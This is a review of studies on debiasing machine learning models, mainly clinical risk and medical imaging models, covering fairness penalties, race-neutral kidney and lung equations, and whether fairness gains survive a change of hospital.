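More recently, Li and colleagues compared traditional and language-model debiasing methods on six tasks about income, reoffending and credit. For the language-model methods, they turned each person's record into a sentence and gave GPT-4o-mini 16 solved examples, chosen or altered to make its answers fairer. The eight traditional methods left gaps in sensitivity 60% smaller on average than the eight language-model methods did, and their accuracy was 11% higher. Using four stronger models, including GPT-5, did not change the overall result on the income data, although newer models have since appeared.

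Earlier studies had reported better results for language models, partly because their test sets had equal numbers of people from each group and with each outcome. If half the patients in each group of the screening example were ill, the same model would flag 50% of group A and 44% of group B, a gap of 6 points instead of 16. When Li and colleagues moved from balanced to natural test sets, the average gap in flag rates more than doubled, and the gap in sensitivity grew by 50%. Balancing doesn't change a model's true sensitivity, so some of the increase in the sensitivity gap may be noise, because the natural test sets had only 512 people, few of whom would have been high earners from the smaller groups.

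The table gives success rates by the standard each comparison allows.

| Comparison | What counts as success | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, traditional methods | Smaller average gap in sensitivity than with no fix | 41 of 48 |
| Li and colleagues, language-model methods | Smaller average gap in sensitivity than with no fix | 35 of 48 |
| Chen and colleagues | Statistically significant improvement in fairness | 46% |
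| Tan and colleagues | Better test results for both groups than a tuned model with no fix | 29 of 90 |

The studies used different methods and data, so the standard explains only part of the variation. In Tan and colleagues' study, both groups did worse than with no fix in 39 of the 90 cases. In medicine, a reasonable starting expectation is that a published method will often narrow the gap it targets but will usually fail to improve results for every group compared with a well-tuned ordinary model. Cruz and Hardt note that researchers in recommender systems and image generation have also found little improvement from newer methods over older, well-tuned ones.

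### The standard datasets

Chen and colleagues cite earlier research that found 90% of fairness papers use at most three datasets. Their own study uses five, which the table describes.

| Dataset | Contents and outcome | Main defects |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 people in a 1994 US census database; income above $50,000 | Old data; the outcome is not a real decision; some groups are tiny |
| COMPAS | About 6,200 defendants in one Florida county; reoffending within two years | One location; the label depends partly on whom the police arrest |
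| German credit | 1,000 bank customers; good or bad credit | A 30% test set has only about 90 people with bad credit |
| Bank marketing | 30,488 clients of a Portuguese bank; opening a deposit account | The outcome is a purchase; only 13% of clients made it |
| Medical expenditure survey | 15,830 Americans; high use of health care | Use of care is not the same as need for it |

Only the last dataset is about health, and its label has the same flaw as the cost label that Obermeyer and colleagues criticised.

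Adult is a particularly weak basis for medical claims. Its creators donated it to a public repository in 1996 as a test of machine learning algorithms, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). When its records are grouped by race and ten-year age band, many groups contain only one person. *Retiring Adult* (2021) introduced larger, newer census datasets to replace it, and Cruz and Hardt used five of these. Yet *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) still calls Adult, COMPAS and a version of the German credit data the field's de facto benchmarks, and Li and colleagues used Adult and COMPAS again in 2026.

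Image research has a similar problem with Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background acts as a shortcut. Tan and colleagues found that many methods improved both accuracy and fairness on Waterbirds but struggled to do so on datasets with real demographic groups. A method that removes an obvious shortcut may therefore handle differences between patients less well than its test results suggest.

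Researchers usually split these datasets at random, so the people in the test set closely resemble those in the training set. The resulting success rates don't measure how well a fix works at hospitals outside the dataset.

### When the same score selects and judges

A test is circular if developers use the same score to choose a fix and to measure its success. Suppose a language model rewrites texts without making them any fairer, and a judge's bias rating for each text goes up or down by 0.2 at random. If the developers keep only the rewrites with better ratings and otherwise return the original, the average rating improves by 0.1 even though the texts are no fairer.

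*When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (Islam, 2026) avoided this by giving each job to a separate model. It used messages about climate change that language models had written for different audiences, including 660 pairs that differed only in whether the audience was male or female, and 1,980 comparisons between age groups. Qwen2.5 proposed rewrites to make the messages in a pair more alike, and DeepSeek-V3.1 helped select which to accept. Gemma 4 then rated how differently the two final messages addressed their readers, without information about the audiences or which messages had changed. Olmo 3.1 repeated the ratings as a second independent judge.

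The analysis also included every pair that the method left unchanged. Counting only the accepted rewrites would have made the method look more effective than it was.

One rule always rewrote the message that scored lower on an index of persuasive language. Its improvement only partly carried over to Gemma's ratings. The overall difference between messages for men and women fell by 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 3, but the average over four aspects of tone did not clearly change. Both measures improved in Olmo's ratings. All these effects were small compared with the differences between the judges' average ratings, which were as large as 0.78 points. A developer should therefore use the same judge and the same instructions before and after a fix.

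Another experiment tested fixes that directly targeted the persuasion index, which counts language expressing agency, certainty and commands. The table shows the results of editing words by fixed rules.

| Comparison | Gap in the index, before and after | Change in tone difference, Gemma | Change in tone difference, Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.727, 0.309 | +0.053 | +0.063 |
| Age | 0.744, 0.298 | +0.041 | +0.053 |

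The edits cut the targeted gap by more than half, but both independent judges rated the messages as more different in tone than before. Two other methods that targeted the index had the same effect. This may be because the index does not measure warmth, one of the four aspects the judges rated.

The model judges may also be wrong. One person rated 160 pairs, and those ratings correlated only weakly to modestly with the models' ratings (0.21 to 0.35). Islam therefore treats the disagreement as a reason to report several measures, and does not claim that readers would notice the change. A developer also needs to check that a rewrite preserves the meaning. One accepted rewrite passed automatic checks on length and shared wording but changed the age group the message addressed and one of its recommendations.

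## Debiasing clinical risk models built on patient records

Most of the trials described so far used data on income, credit or reoffending. Clinical risk models also learn from tables with one row per person, so the same debiasing methods can be applied to them. The methods may not have the same effect, because patient records differ from credit and hiring data in ways that matter for fairness.

### How patient records differ

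Many diseases are more common in some groups than in others. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) shows why equal screening rates can therefore harm patients, using a model of diabetes risk trained on about 18,000 American adults from a national health survey. Screening is usually worthwhile above a risk of 1.5%, which 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients exceed. To screen all groups at the same rate, a clinic would have to screen white patients above a risk of about 1% and Asian patients only above about 2.5%. Equalising hiring rates moves jobs from one group to another, but diabetes screening is not scarce, so equalising its rates harms people in both groups. Some white patients would have a test that isn't worthwhile for them, and some Asian patients would miss a worthwhile one.

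Whether an outcome is recorded often depends on the patient's access to care. Participants in the survey took a blood test and reported whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with diabetes. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model on the doctors' diagnoses alone, it underestimated risk in every group, most severely for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. This happened even though the model had race and ethnicity as inputs.

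Some outcomes are missing from patient records. *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) predicted ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke from the insurance claims of 5.8 million Americans. The outcome was unknown for 82% of them because they started a statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug), died or left the insurer too early. The share was 80% for white patients and 94% for patients whose race was recorded as "other". The researchers compensated by giving extra weight to similar patients with known outcomes, which works only if the records capture why people drop out.

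Missing test results can also be informative. A doctor who sees no sign of kidney disease may not order a kidney test, so a missing result suggests good health. But a result may also be missing because the patient could not get an appointment, which is not evidence of good health. If the first reason is more common in the training data, the model learns to associate missing tests with low risk and underestimates the risk of patients with poor access to care.

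Doctors often use a fixed risk threshold to decide whom to treat, so a fix that distorts the risk estimates changes who gets treated. A bank that ranks applicants by score can still lend to the right people even if every score is too high, as long as the order is right.

### FairSelect

In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) tested debiasing methods under ideal conditions and then on real patient data. Their software trains a model without any fix, then with each fix separately, and then with combinations of fixes from different stages. It covers seven types of model and most standard debiasing methods, including reweighing, massaging, exponentiated gradient and reject-option adjustment. The main measure was the equalized-odds gap between groups defined by race and sex, on a scale from 0 (equal error rates) to 1.

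To create the ideal conditions, the researchers generated artificial patients loosely based on glaucoma treatment data. Each dataset contained the problem that one method was designed to correct. For example, one had very few patients from some groups, and another had wrong labels for borderline cases.

The real task was to predict strokes within two years in 11,160 American patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that makes strokes more likely. The models used 385 inputs from health records, including diagnoses, medication and blood pressure. The table shows the average changes compared with the same type of model without a fix.

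| Data and method | Equalized-odds gap | Gap in flag rates | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, single fix | −0.0175 | −0.0153 | −0.0014 | −0.0036 |
| Artificial, combined fixes | −0.0331 | −0.0285 | −0.0125 | −0.0206 |
| Stroke, single fix | +0.0720 | +0.0608 | −0.0110 | −0.0150 |
| Stroke, combined fixes | +0.1627 | +0.1589 | −0.0480 | −0.0262 |

Single fixes narrowed the equalized-odds gap by less than 2 percentage points on average, even on artificial data built to suit them. On the stroke data, the gap narrowed in only 22.3% of runs with a single fix and 26.2% of runs with combined fixes. Combining fixes nearly doubled the average benefit on the artificial data, but it more than doubled the average harm on the real data.

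Some combinations did well, and the best result came from a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The researchers reweighed its training data and trained several versions on samples balanced across the groups. Its equalized-odds gap fell from 0.063 to 0.014, while its AUROC fell only from 0.824 to 0.813.

### Why the stroke result is hard to interpret

The stroke data also differed from the artificial data in that the training and test patients came from different populations. The models were trained on patients from six states in 2018 and 2019 and tested on patients from five other states in 2020 and 2021. Strokes were about twice as common among the test patients (14.8% against 7.1%), and 28% of the test patients were Black, compared with 9% of the training patients. A weight or threshold that suits the first population may be wrong for the second. Without a comparison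 on new patients from the original states, nobody can tell how much of the failure came from the change in population.

Some groups were also small. The test set had 679 Black patients. If strokes were equally common in all groups, about 100 of these patients had a stroke, or roughly 50 of each sex. The random forest's improvement of 5 percentage points could then amount to two or three patients. Since this was the best result among many combinations, chance could easily explain it.

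The average changes are also misleading. The random forest's gap started at 0.063, so it could fall by at most 0.063 but rise by up to 0.937. A few bad runs can outweigh many small improvements in the average. The share of runs that narrowed the gap is not skewed this way, and it was still below 30% on both fairness measures.

A few of the published figures look wrong. The decision tree's baseline gap is 1.000, which would mean an error rate was 0% in one group and 100% in another. That is implausible for four groups of this size. For the support vector machine, the paper reports that a combination of fixes cut the gap by 0.362, to 0.138. But it gives that model's baseline as 0.174, so the reduction would be only 0.036.

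The study suggests that a debiasing method can work on the problem it was designed for and still widen the gap at new hospitals. A hospital that buys a debiased model from elsewhere is in much the same position as the test patients' hospitals were. The study is only weak evidence about which method is best, and it doesn't show that debiasing fails on clinical data in general.

### Fairness penalties and calibrated risk

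Fixes have also done harm when researchers tested them on patients from the same database used for training, so a change of hospital cannot be the whole explanation. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) studied 25 combinations of database, outcome and protected attribute. Their data covered 8.1 million people with American health insurance, 198,644 patients at Stanford's hospitals and 26,170 intensive care patients in Boston. The outcomes included death in hospital, long stays and readmission within 30 days. For each combination, they trained neural networks with six fairness penalties at ten strengths.

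Penalties meant to enforce equal opportunity or equalized odds made predictions worse within every group, with few exceptions, and usually worsened calibration too. At its strongest setting, the equal-opportunity penalty slightly increased the difference it targeted between men's and women's readmission scores.

Demographic parity penalties had more varied effects and sometimes helped. One such penalty raised the AUROC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69 in the model of readmission at Stanford. But the test set contained only about 45 Black patients who were readmitted, too few to rule out chance. The researchers say that a constraint might reduce accuracy less than their penalties did.

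In a 2022 study of models that predict heart attack and stroke risk, Pfohl and colleagues compared ordinary training on all patients with separate models for each group, penalties on differences in performance between groups, and group DRO, which concentrates on the worst-off group. They measured each method's net benefit for each group at the guideline risk thresholds of 7.5% and 20%. No alternative was consistently better than ordinary training. A few brought small gains, but only because their scores were better calibrated. Once the researchers corrected every model's thresholds for miscalibration, no alternative beat ordinary training for any group.

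They then added a penalty for violating equalized odds. A strong penalty pulled all the predictions towards the average risk, so the model overestimated the risk of low-risk patients and underestimated that of high-risk patients. Error rates became nearly equal across racial groups, but net benefit fell in every group. Correcting the thresholds recovered most of the lost benefit, and the gaps in error rates came back, as large as under ordinary training or larger. The penalty had equalised the error rates largely by making the risk estimates wrong. (A weak penalty slightly improved calibration, because the ordinary model had overestimated everyone's risk.)

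These results support a simple policy of training an accurate model, checking its calibration in each group and choosing the threshold on clinical grounds. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues, 2024) also proposes judging models by net benefit in each group, partly to avoid levelling down. But the policy assumes, as Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge, that errors in the recorded outcome do not differ between groups and that everyone above the threshold can have the treatment. If doctors underdiagnose one group, Pfohl and colleagues recommend checking calibration against a better measure of illness, as Obermeyer and colleagues did for the cost algorithm.

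### Results on other clinical tasks

*Accuracy-fairness trade-off in ML for healthcare* (Dehghani, Paiva and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable figures. Adversarial training improved fairness by 95% in breast cancer diagnosis with no loss of accuracy. Reweighing improved it by 41% in stroke prediction, and reject-option adjustment by nearly 50% in Alzheimer's detection. These are the best results for each task, whereas the FairSelect averages include every failure, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. A different method worked best on each task, so a developer could not have used the first task to choose a method for the second. As in FairSelect, combining fixes from several stages did not consistently help.

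*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) shows who is worse off when a gap between patient groups closes. The study used 366,825 records of outpatient opioid treatment with drugs such as methadone. Its models predicted which patients would drop out early, so that clinics could offer them reminders, counselling or transport. The best model had an AUROC of only 0.69.

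In the records, 60% of Black patients and 53% of white patients dropped out, but the models' false positive rates for the two groups differed by much more, 25 to 30 percentage points. This is probably because the models were weak. A weak model gives most patients scores close to the average, which here is near 50%, so a modest difference in scores between the groups can put a much larger share of Black patients than white patients above a threshold near that average.

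| Model | Gap without a fix | Reweighing | Exponentiated gradient | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 29.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Random forest | 25.3 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 26.8 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Neural network | 28.3 | 4.3 | Not tested | 19.9 |

The table gives the gap in false positive rates between Black and white patients, in percentage points. All three methods cut the gap sharply, except group thresholds on the neural network. But the gap often narrowed because more white patients had false alarms, and sometimes the rate rose in both groups. Group thresholds also often lowered sensitivity in every group compared, which is a clear case of levelling down. A false alarm does little harm if it only leads to an extra phone call, so missed patients matter more for this use.

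Whether debiasing appeared to work also depended on how the disparity was measured. When Wang and colleagues reweighed the data by age, the ratio between the lowest and highest false positive rates across three age bands improved in all four models, but the gap between patients over 55 and everyone younger widened in two of them, from 5.3 to 7.5 points and from 4.4 to 7.4.

None of these fixes addresses how the label was defined. The study counted patients as dropping out if they stopped attending, but not if the clinic expelled them or they went to jail. If expulsion or jail is more common in one group, the records will understate how often its members lose treatment.

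Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, predicted readmission within 30 days for patients with diabetes at 130 American hospitals. To reduce bias, they tried using missing data as a signal, with inputs that marked which values were missing. They also weighted the racial groups to match a target population, but did not use race as an input. They then built new models in the same way on a dataset of insurance claims.

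| Measure | Diabetes, before and after | Claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in flag rates between racial groups | 20.6 points, 12.4 points | 69.3 points, 73.0 points |
| Lowest group sensitivity divided by highest | 0.44, 0.29 | 0.66, 0.63 |
| AUROC | 0.648, 0.640 | 0.798, 0.796 |
| Brier score (average squared error; lower is better) | 0.231, 0.213 | 0.187, 0.183 |

On the diabetes data, flag rates became more equal, but sensitivity appeared to become less equal, with wide margins of error. Flag rates did not become more equal on the claims data. This is weaker evidence of failure than a result from real records would be, because the claims were synthetic records that the American government publishes for practice, and they may not preserve real differences between groups. The design also cannot separate the effect of the weights from that of the information about missing values.

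A more basic problem is that a doctor could not use either model's scores as risks. About 11% of the diabetes patients returned within 30 days, so a model that gave everyone a risk of 11% would have a Brier score of about 0.10, less than half that of either model. The two models probably do worse because training gave readmitted patients as much total weight as all the others, which pushes the risk scores far above the true risks. The fix reduced this error slightly.

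### Removing race from clinical equations

Removing race from a model's inputs is the only fix that medicine has adopted on a large scale, and its effects have depended on how the model used race. In the opioid study, removing race barely changed overall performance, but gaps between the groups remained, probably because other inputs acted as proxies for race.

In the diabetes example, removing race and ethnicity made screening decisions worse. Without them, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues' model estimated a 1.15% risk of diabetes for a 30-year-old Asian patient of normal weight, although nearly 2% of such patients have the disease. Overall, almost 14% of Asian patients would miss a worthwhile screening, and about 9% of white patients would have an unnecessary one. Many of these errors may matter little, since a patient with a true risk of 1.6% gains almost nothing from screening. The researchers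 also accept that a clinic might leave race out for other reasons, such as to avoid encouraging the belief that races differ by nature, but they argue that the clinic should know how this affects its screening decisions.

Kidney equations are a case where the gains and losses from debiasing have been measured. They estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood, mainly from the level of creatinine, a waste product. A widely used American equation raised the result by 16% for Black patients, which made their kidneys appear healthier and could delay a diagnosis or a place on the transplant list. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) compared this equation and its possible replacements with directly measured filtration. The table shows the median errors, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size.

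| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Old equation with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| Old equation with the race adjustment deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| New equation fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting the race adjustment from the creatinine equation nearly doubled the size of the error for Black patients and reversed its direction. Refitting the equation without race spread the error over both groups. Black patients now reach the thresholds for diagnosis and referral sooner, but other patients reach them later. An estimate of kidney function that is too low can also lead a doctor to withhold a drug or reduce its dose. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, improved accuracy and reduced the differences between the groups more than either change to the creatinine equation did, even without race.

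Lung function equations raise a different question because they define what counts as normal. Clinicians compare a patient's breathing test result with the value the equations predict for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Older equations also used race and predicted lower values for Black patients. If pollution or poverty had reduced lung function in the healthy Black people in the reference group, the equations treated that harm as normal.

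*Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (Diao, He and colleagues, 2024) estimated the effects of switching to race-neutral equations in the United States. The switch would classify 141% more Black people and 69% fewer white people as having one broad type of lung impairment. Yearly disability payments would increase by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and decrease by $0.5 billion for white veterans. But a diagnosis can also disqualify people from certain jobs. The race-based and race-neutral equations predicted symptoms, hospital use and death about equally well. Race therefore added little to these predictions, whereas in the diabetes model it corrected an error in the risk estimates.

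### Classifiers of clinical text

A classifier that reads doctors' notes and flags patients produces the same kinds of error as a model built on tables, so a developer can apply the same penalties and constraints to it. As with résumés, a patient's group is hard to hide, because a note may mention that the patient needs an interpreter.

In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) trained the language model BERT on intensive care notes and used its representations for more than 50 prediction tasks. Performance differed significantly by gender, ethnicity, language and insurance, often in favour of the majority group. The researchers also tried adversarial training to remove group information from the representations, but warned of its shortcomings. This fits the earlier finding that a new model can often recover the group from them after such training.

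Evidence on fairness penalties is less direct. The Stanford models in Pfohl and colleagues' 2020 study used medical concepts extracted from notes alongside diagnoses and test results. The penalties generally reduced these models' performance too, but the study did not isolate the effect of the text. A developer who penalises a text classifier should therefore check its calibration in each group, as with any other risk model, and compare its labels with a source other than the notes. If doctors wrote less about one group's symptoms, both the notes and any diagnosis taken from them will understate that group's illness.

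## Medical imaging models, and whether fairness survives a change of hospital

Medical imaging researchers have tested the same models at the hospital that supplied the training data and at other hospitals, a comparison the FairSelect study lacked.

A patient's demographic group is also very hard to remove from an image. A deep learning model can predict sex, age and self-reported race from a chest X-ray, though radiologists cannot identify race this way. An image has no race, sex or age column to delete, so most fixes for imaging models change how the model is trained.

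### Results at the original hospital

*MEDFAIR* (2022), a benchmark for medical imaging, compared ordinary training with ten alternatives, including resampling, adversarial training and group DRO. The comparison used more than 7,000 models trained on ten datasets of X-rays, CT and MRI scans, skin photographs and eye images. No method was significantly better than ordinary training on overall AUROC, the worst-off group's AUROC or the gap between groups. Five datasets had fewer than 1,000 images, so the benchmark could have missed a modest improvement. SWAD, which ranked first on overall and worst-group AUROC, averages a model's weights over many training steps and uses no information about groups.

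The rule for choosing among ordinary models made a clearer difference. One rule was to pick the model with the highest overall performance. Another was to consider only models in which no group could do better without another doing worse, and pick the one with the best result for the worst-off group. The second rule, which requires no debiasing method, significantly improved that group's AUROC without significantly lowering overall AUROC.

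*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary training with nine alternatives on two large chest X-ray datasets, MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital and CheXpert from Stanford. No method beat simple balancing, which repeats images from smaller groups until all groups are the same size. Adversarial training and two fairness penalties achieved equalized odds between ethnic groups only at strengths that lowered AUROC and worsened calibration for every group.

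The study also found errors in the labels, which a rule-based program had extracted from radiologists' written reports. When a radiologist reread 1,200 reports that the program had labelled "no finding", only 64.1% of the labels were correct. Label accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40. The models also performed worst on older patients, so label errors may explain part of the age gap.

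Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Mitigation*, report better results with less computation. They kept a trained image model fixed and replaced only its last layer with boosted decision trees, so they fitted about 20,000 parameters instead of 8 million. The table shows the share of women with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) whose condition the model missed.

| | White | Asian | Black | Largest gap |
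|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 15.9% | 13.6% | 15.4% | 2.3 points |
| After | 14.9% | 13.9% | 14.3% | 1.0 point |

The gap in false positive rates also roughly halved, from 1.5 to 0.7 percentage points. Two of the three groups did better and the third barely changed, so the gap did not narrow mainly by making results worse for some patients. But the original gap was small, the comparison has no confidence intervals, and only 7% of the images came from Black patients. The miss rates also imply a sensitivity of about 85%, although the researchers say they chose thresholds that kept it above 95%.

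The best version of the method, which also trained the model on images it was uncertain about, narrowed gaps between groups at a second hospital too. That is encouraging evidence that the method transfers between hospitals, but the gaps are harder to interpret because Mottez and colleagues compared the area under the precision-recall curve. This measure depends on positive predictive value, so it tends to be higher where a disease is more common. In their data, 18.3% of Black patients and 11.5% of white patients had an enlarged heart, so the groups' scores would differ even if the model had the same sensitivity and false positive rate for both.

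### Whether a closed gap stays closed

The largest test of site transfer is Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, which covered every combination of:

- four tasks: detecting an enlarged heart, pleural effusion, a collapsed lung or "no finding"
- four attributes: age, race, sex, and sex combined with race
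- six training methods: ordinary training, resampling, group DRO, two forms of adversarial training, and weight averaging
- twelve settings for each method, each repeated with three random starts.

They then tested the models on five other chest X-ray datasets. They measured fairness as the gap between groups in the share of ill patients whom a model missed or wrongly cleared.

At the original hospital, the fixes worked. Ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Group DRO and adversarial training could close this gap while keeping AUROC similar. But on the "no finding" task, models with smaller gaps in missed illness had larger gaps in calibration error. The correlation between the two gaps ranged from −0.45 to −0.85, depending on the attribute.

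This success seems to contradict the two earlier benchmarks, perhaps largely because the studies measured different things. Raising every score in one group by the same amount lets a model detect more of that group's ill patients at a given threshold, but it does not change the group's AUROC, which *MEDFAIR* used to measure gaps. Raising the scores also makes them less accurate as estimates of risk, which would explain the worse calibration. Zhang and colleagues did examine sensitivity, but they selected models by the worst-off group's AUROC, which favoured penalties too weak to close the gaps.

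A model's AUROC at the hospital where it was trained predicted its AUROC at the other hospitals, but its fairness often did not carry over as predictably. Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the models' fairness gaps at the training hospital and at the others for each of the 16 combinations of task and attribute.

| Correlation between the gap at home and the gap elsewhere | Combinations |
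|---|---|
| 0.5 or higher | 8 |
| Positive but below 0.5 | 3 |
| Negative | 5 |

The correlation between a model's fairness where it was trained and its fairness elsewhere was 0.98 for pleural effusion and age, so choosing a fairer model at the training site also gave a fairer one elsewhere. For a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so the models that looked fairest at the training site tended to be less fair elsewhere. Only one of the five outside datasets, CheXpert, recorded race, so there is less evidence on race than the number of datasets suggests.

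The researchers also split the gap at a new hospital into parts:

gap at new hospital = gap at home + change for group 1 − change for group 2

They illustrate this with an ordinary model that moved from CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR. On CheXpert, its rates of wrongly clearing ill women and ill men differed by only 0.1 percentage points. After the move, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. Equalising the rates on CheXpert could not have prevented this, because they were already almost equal.

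### Why encoding less about the group can help

Developers often have no data from the hospitals that will use their model. Yang and colleagues therefore tested eight rules for choosing a model using only the developer's own data, in 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute. They considered only models whose AUROC was close to that of the best ordinary model, and compared each choice with the model that was fairest at the new site.

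Models that encoded the least information about the patient's group had smaller fairness gaps at other hospitals, on average, than models chosen for having the smallest gap at the hospital where they were trained. The researchers measured encoding by training a simple classifier to predict the group from each model's internal representation. Among the training methods, the adversarial one that removes group information regardless of the outcome did best.

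A likely explanation is that a model can reach equal error rates at its home hospital through two errors that cancel out. Suppose a disease is harder to see on women's X-rays there, so the visible signs alone would identify 70% of ill women and 80% of ill men. The disease is also more common among women at that hospital, so a model that recognises sex gives them slightly higher scores. This raises their sensitivity to 80% and closes the gap. At another hospital, women's images are as clear as men's, and the signs alone would identify 80% of both. The same increase in scores now raises women's sensitivity to, say, 88%, which is 8 points above men's. A model without information about sex would have had a gap of 10 points at the home hospital and none at the new one.

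The evidence for the rule is weaker than it looks from the published p-values. One of them is about 10⁻⁹³, which is too small to get from 42 results with the test used. The analysis probably treated 1,000 random redraws of the data as independent observations. The 42 combinations also overlap, because they share five datasets.

Removing more group information is not always better. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of removing it. Overall removal makes the representation look the same in both groups, which targets demographic parity. Removal within outcomes does this separately for ill and well patients, which targets equalized odds. The table shows their results for detecting pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) in CheXpert, after they removed half of the women with the condition to create a difference in base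 rates.

| | Ordinary training | Overall removal | Removal within outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for predicting sex (0.5 is chance) | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| AUROC for the disease | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Gap in flag rates | 15 points | 1 point | 5 points |
| Equalized-odds gap | 10 points | 5 points | 2 points |
| Gap in average prediction error | 1 point | 10 points | 7 points |

Both methods narrowed the equalized-odds gap with little loss of AUROC, but both worsened calibration between the sexes. On a Dutch census dataset, overall removal widened the equalized-odds gap from 5 to 31 points and cut AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71. Removal was nearly complete there, leaving an AUROC of 0.52 for predicting the group. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found benefits because their methods removed only part of the information. This explanation would reconcile their theory with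 Yang and colleagues' results, but the two datasets also differ in many other ways.

In experiments by Jones and colleagues, removal also helped with only some kinds of bias. When the training and test images came from the same unaltered dataset, removal lowered accuracy or left it unchanged in all 11 combinations of dataset and attribute.

A developer choosing between models with similar AUROC and calibration can reasonably prefer the one that encodes less information about the patient's group. If base rates differ between groups, removing group information within each outcome is safer than removing it overall. Either way, the developer still needs to test the model at the new hospital.

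### What can change between hospitals

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, divide distribution shift into three components:

- **Demographic shift** is a change in who the patients are, such as an older population.
- **Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs of otherwise similar patients, such as images from a different camera.
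- **Label shift** is a change in how common the outcome is among similar patients, or in how doctors record it.

A compound shift combines several of these. A new scanner, for example, may produce different images and also attract different patients.

Each fairness measure carries over to a new hospital under its own condition. In the table, X stands for the model's inputs, G for the patient's group, Y for the outcome and H for the hospital. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "once we know".

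| Measure | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in flag rates | X ⊥ H given G | Within each group, patients' inputs follow the same pattern at both hospitals |
| Gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate | X ⊥ H given Y, G | Ill patients in each group look the same to the model at both hospitals, and so do well patients |
| Error rate among patients with the same inputs | Y ⊥ H given X | Patients with the same inputs are equally likely to have the outcome at both hospitals |

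The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since a gap can also stay the same by luck.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, work out the case where only the base rates within groups change. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in two groups, and 20% of each group is ill at the home hospital. At a new hospital, 30% of group A and 10% of group B are ill. With p as the base rate, the share of patients flagged is:

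flag rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false positive rate

| | Home, both groups | New hospital, group A | New hospital, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Flag rate | 24% | 31% | 17% |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 77% | 47% |

The model still satisfies equalized odds, but it no longer satisfies demographic parity or equal positive predictive value. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful model cannot keep demographic parity after such a change unless the shifts in the base rates happen to cancel out. In this example, both base rates would have to rise or fall by the same amount.

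The formula also works in reverse. If sensitivity and false positive rate have not changed, a hospital can estimate each group's base rate from the flag rate, without knowing who is ill:

base rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

For group A, this gives a base rate of (0.31 − 0.10)/0.70 = 30%. If the model flagged only 6% of group B, the formula would give a negative base rate, which would mean that something other than disease frequency had changed. A plausible base rate does not prove that only disease frequency changed, because many other changes also produce plausible numbers.

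The assumption is reasonable when a disease becomes more common without looking different. It is doubtful when a hospital uses different equipment or receives more advanced cases, which are often easier to detect. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that real hospitals often differ in these ways. They measured the gap between groups in missed illness, which would have stayed the same if only disease frequency had changed and the threshold had been kept fixed. But they set thresholds separately for each dataset, which may explain some of the change in the gap.

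### A test for what has changed

Schrouff and colleagues developed a test that needs data from both hospitals, including a small labelled set from the new one:

1. Draw a diagram of which variables influence which. For skin disease, age and sex influence which condition a patient has, and all three influence the photograph.
2. Take one variable and weight the patients so that everything that influences it has the same distribution at both hospitals. A model that predicts which hospital a patient came from supplies the weights.
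3. Compare the variable's weighted averages. For an image, compare a model's outputs instead of the pixels.
4. Repeat this on random samples of the patients. A significant difference means that the hospital affects the variable directly.

The weighting prevents a false conclusion about why disease rates differ between hospitals. Suppose 10% of younger patients and 30% of older patients have a disease at both hospitals. If 50% of patients are older at the first hospital and 80% at the second, the overall rates are 20% and 26%. After weighting by age, the rates are identical, so the hospitals differ only in their mix of younger and older patients.

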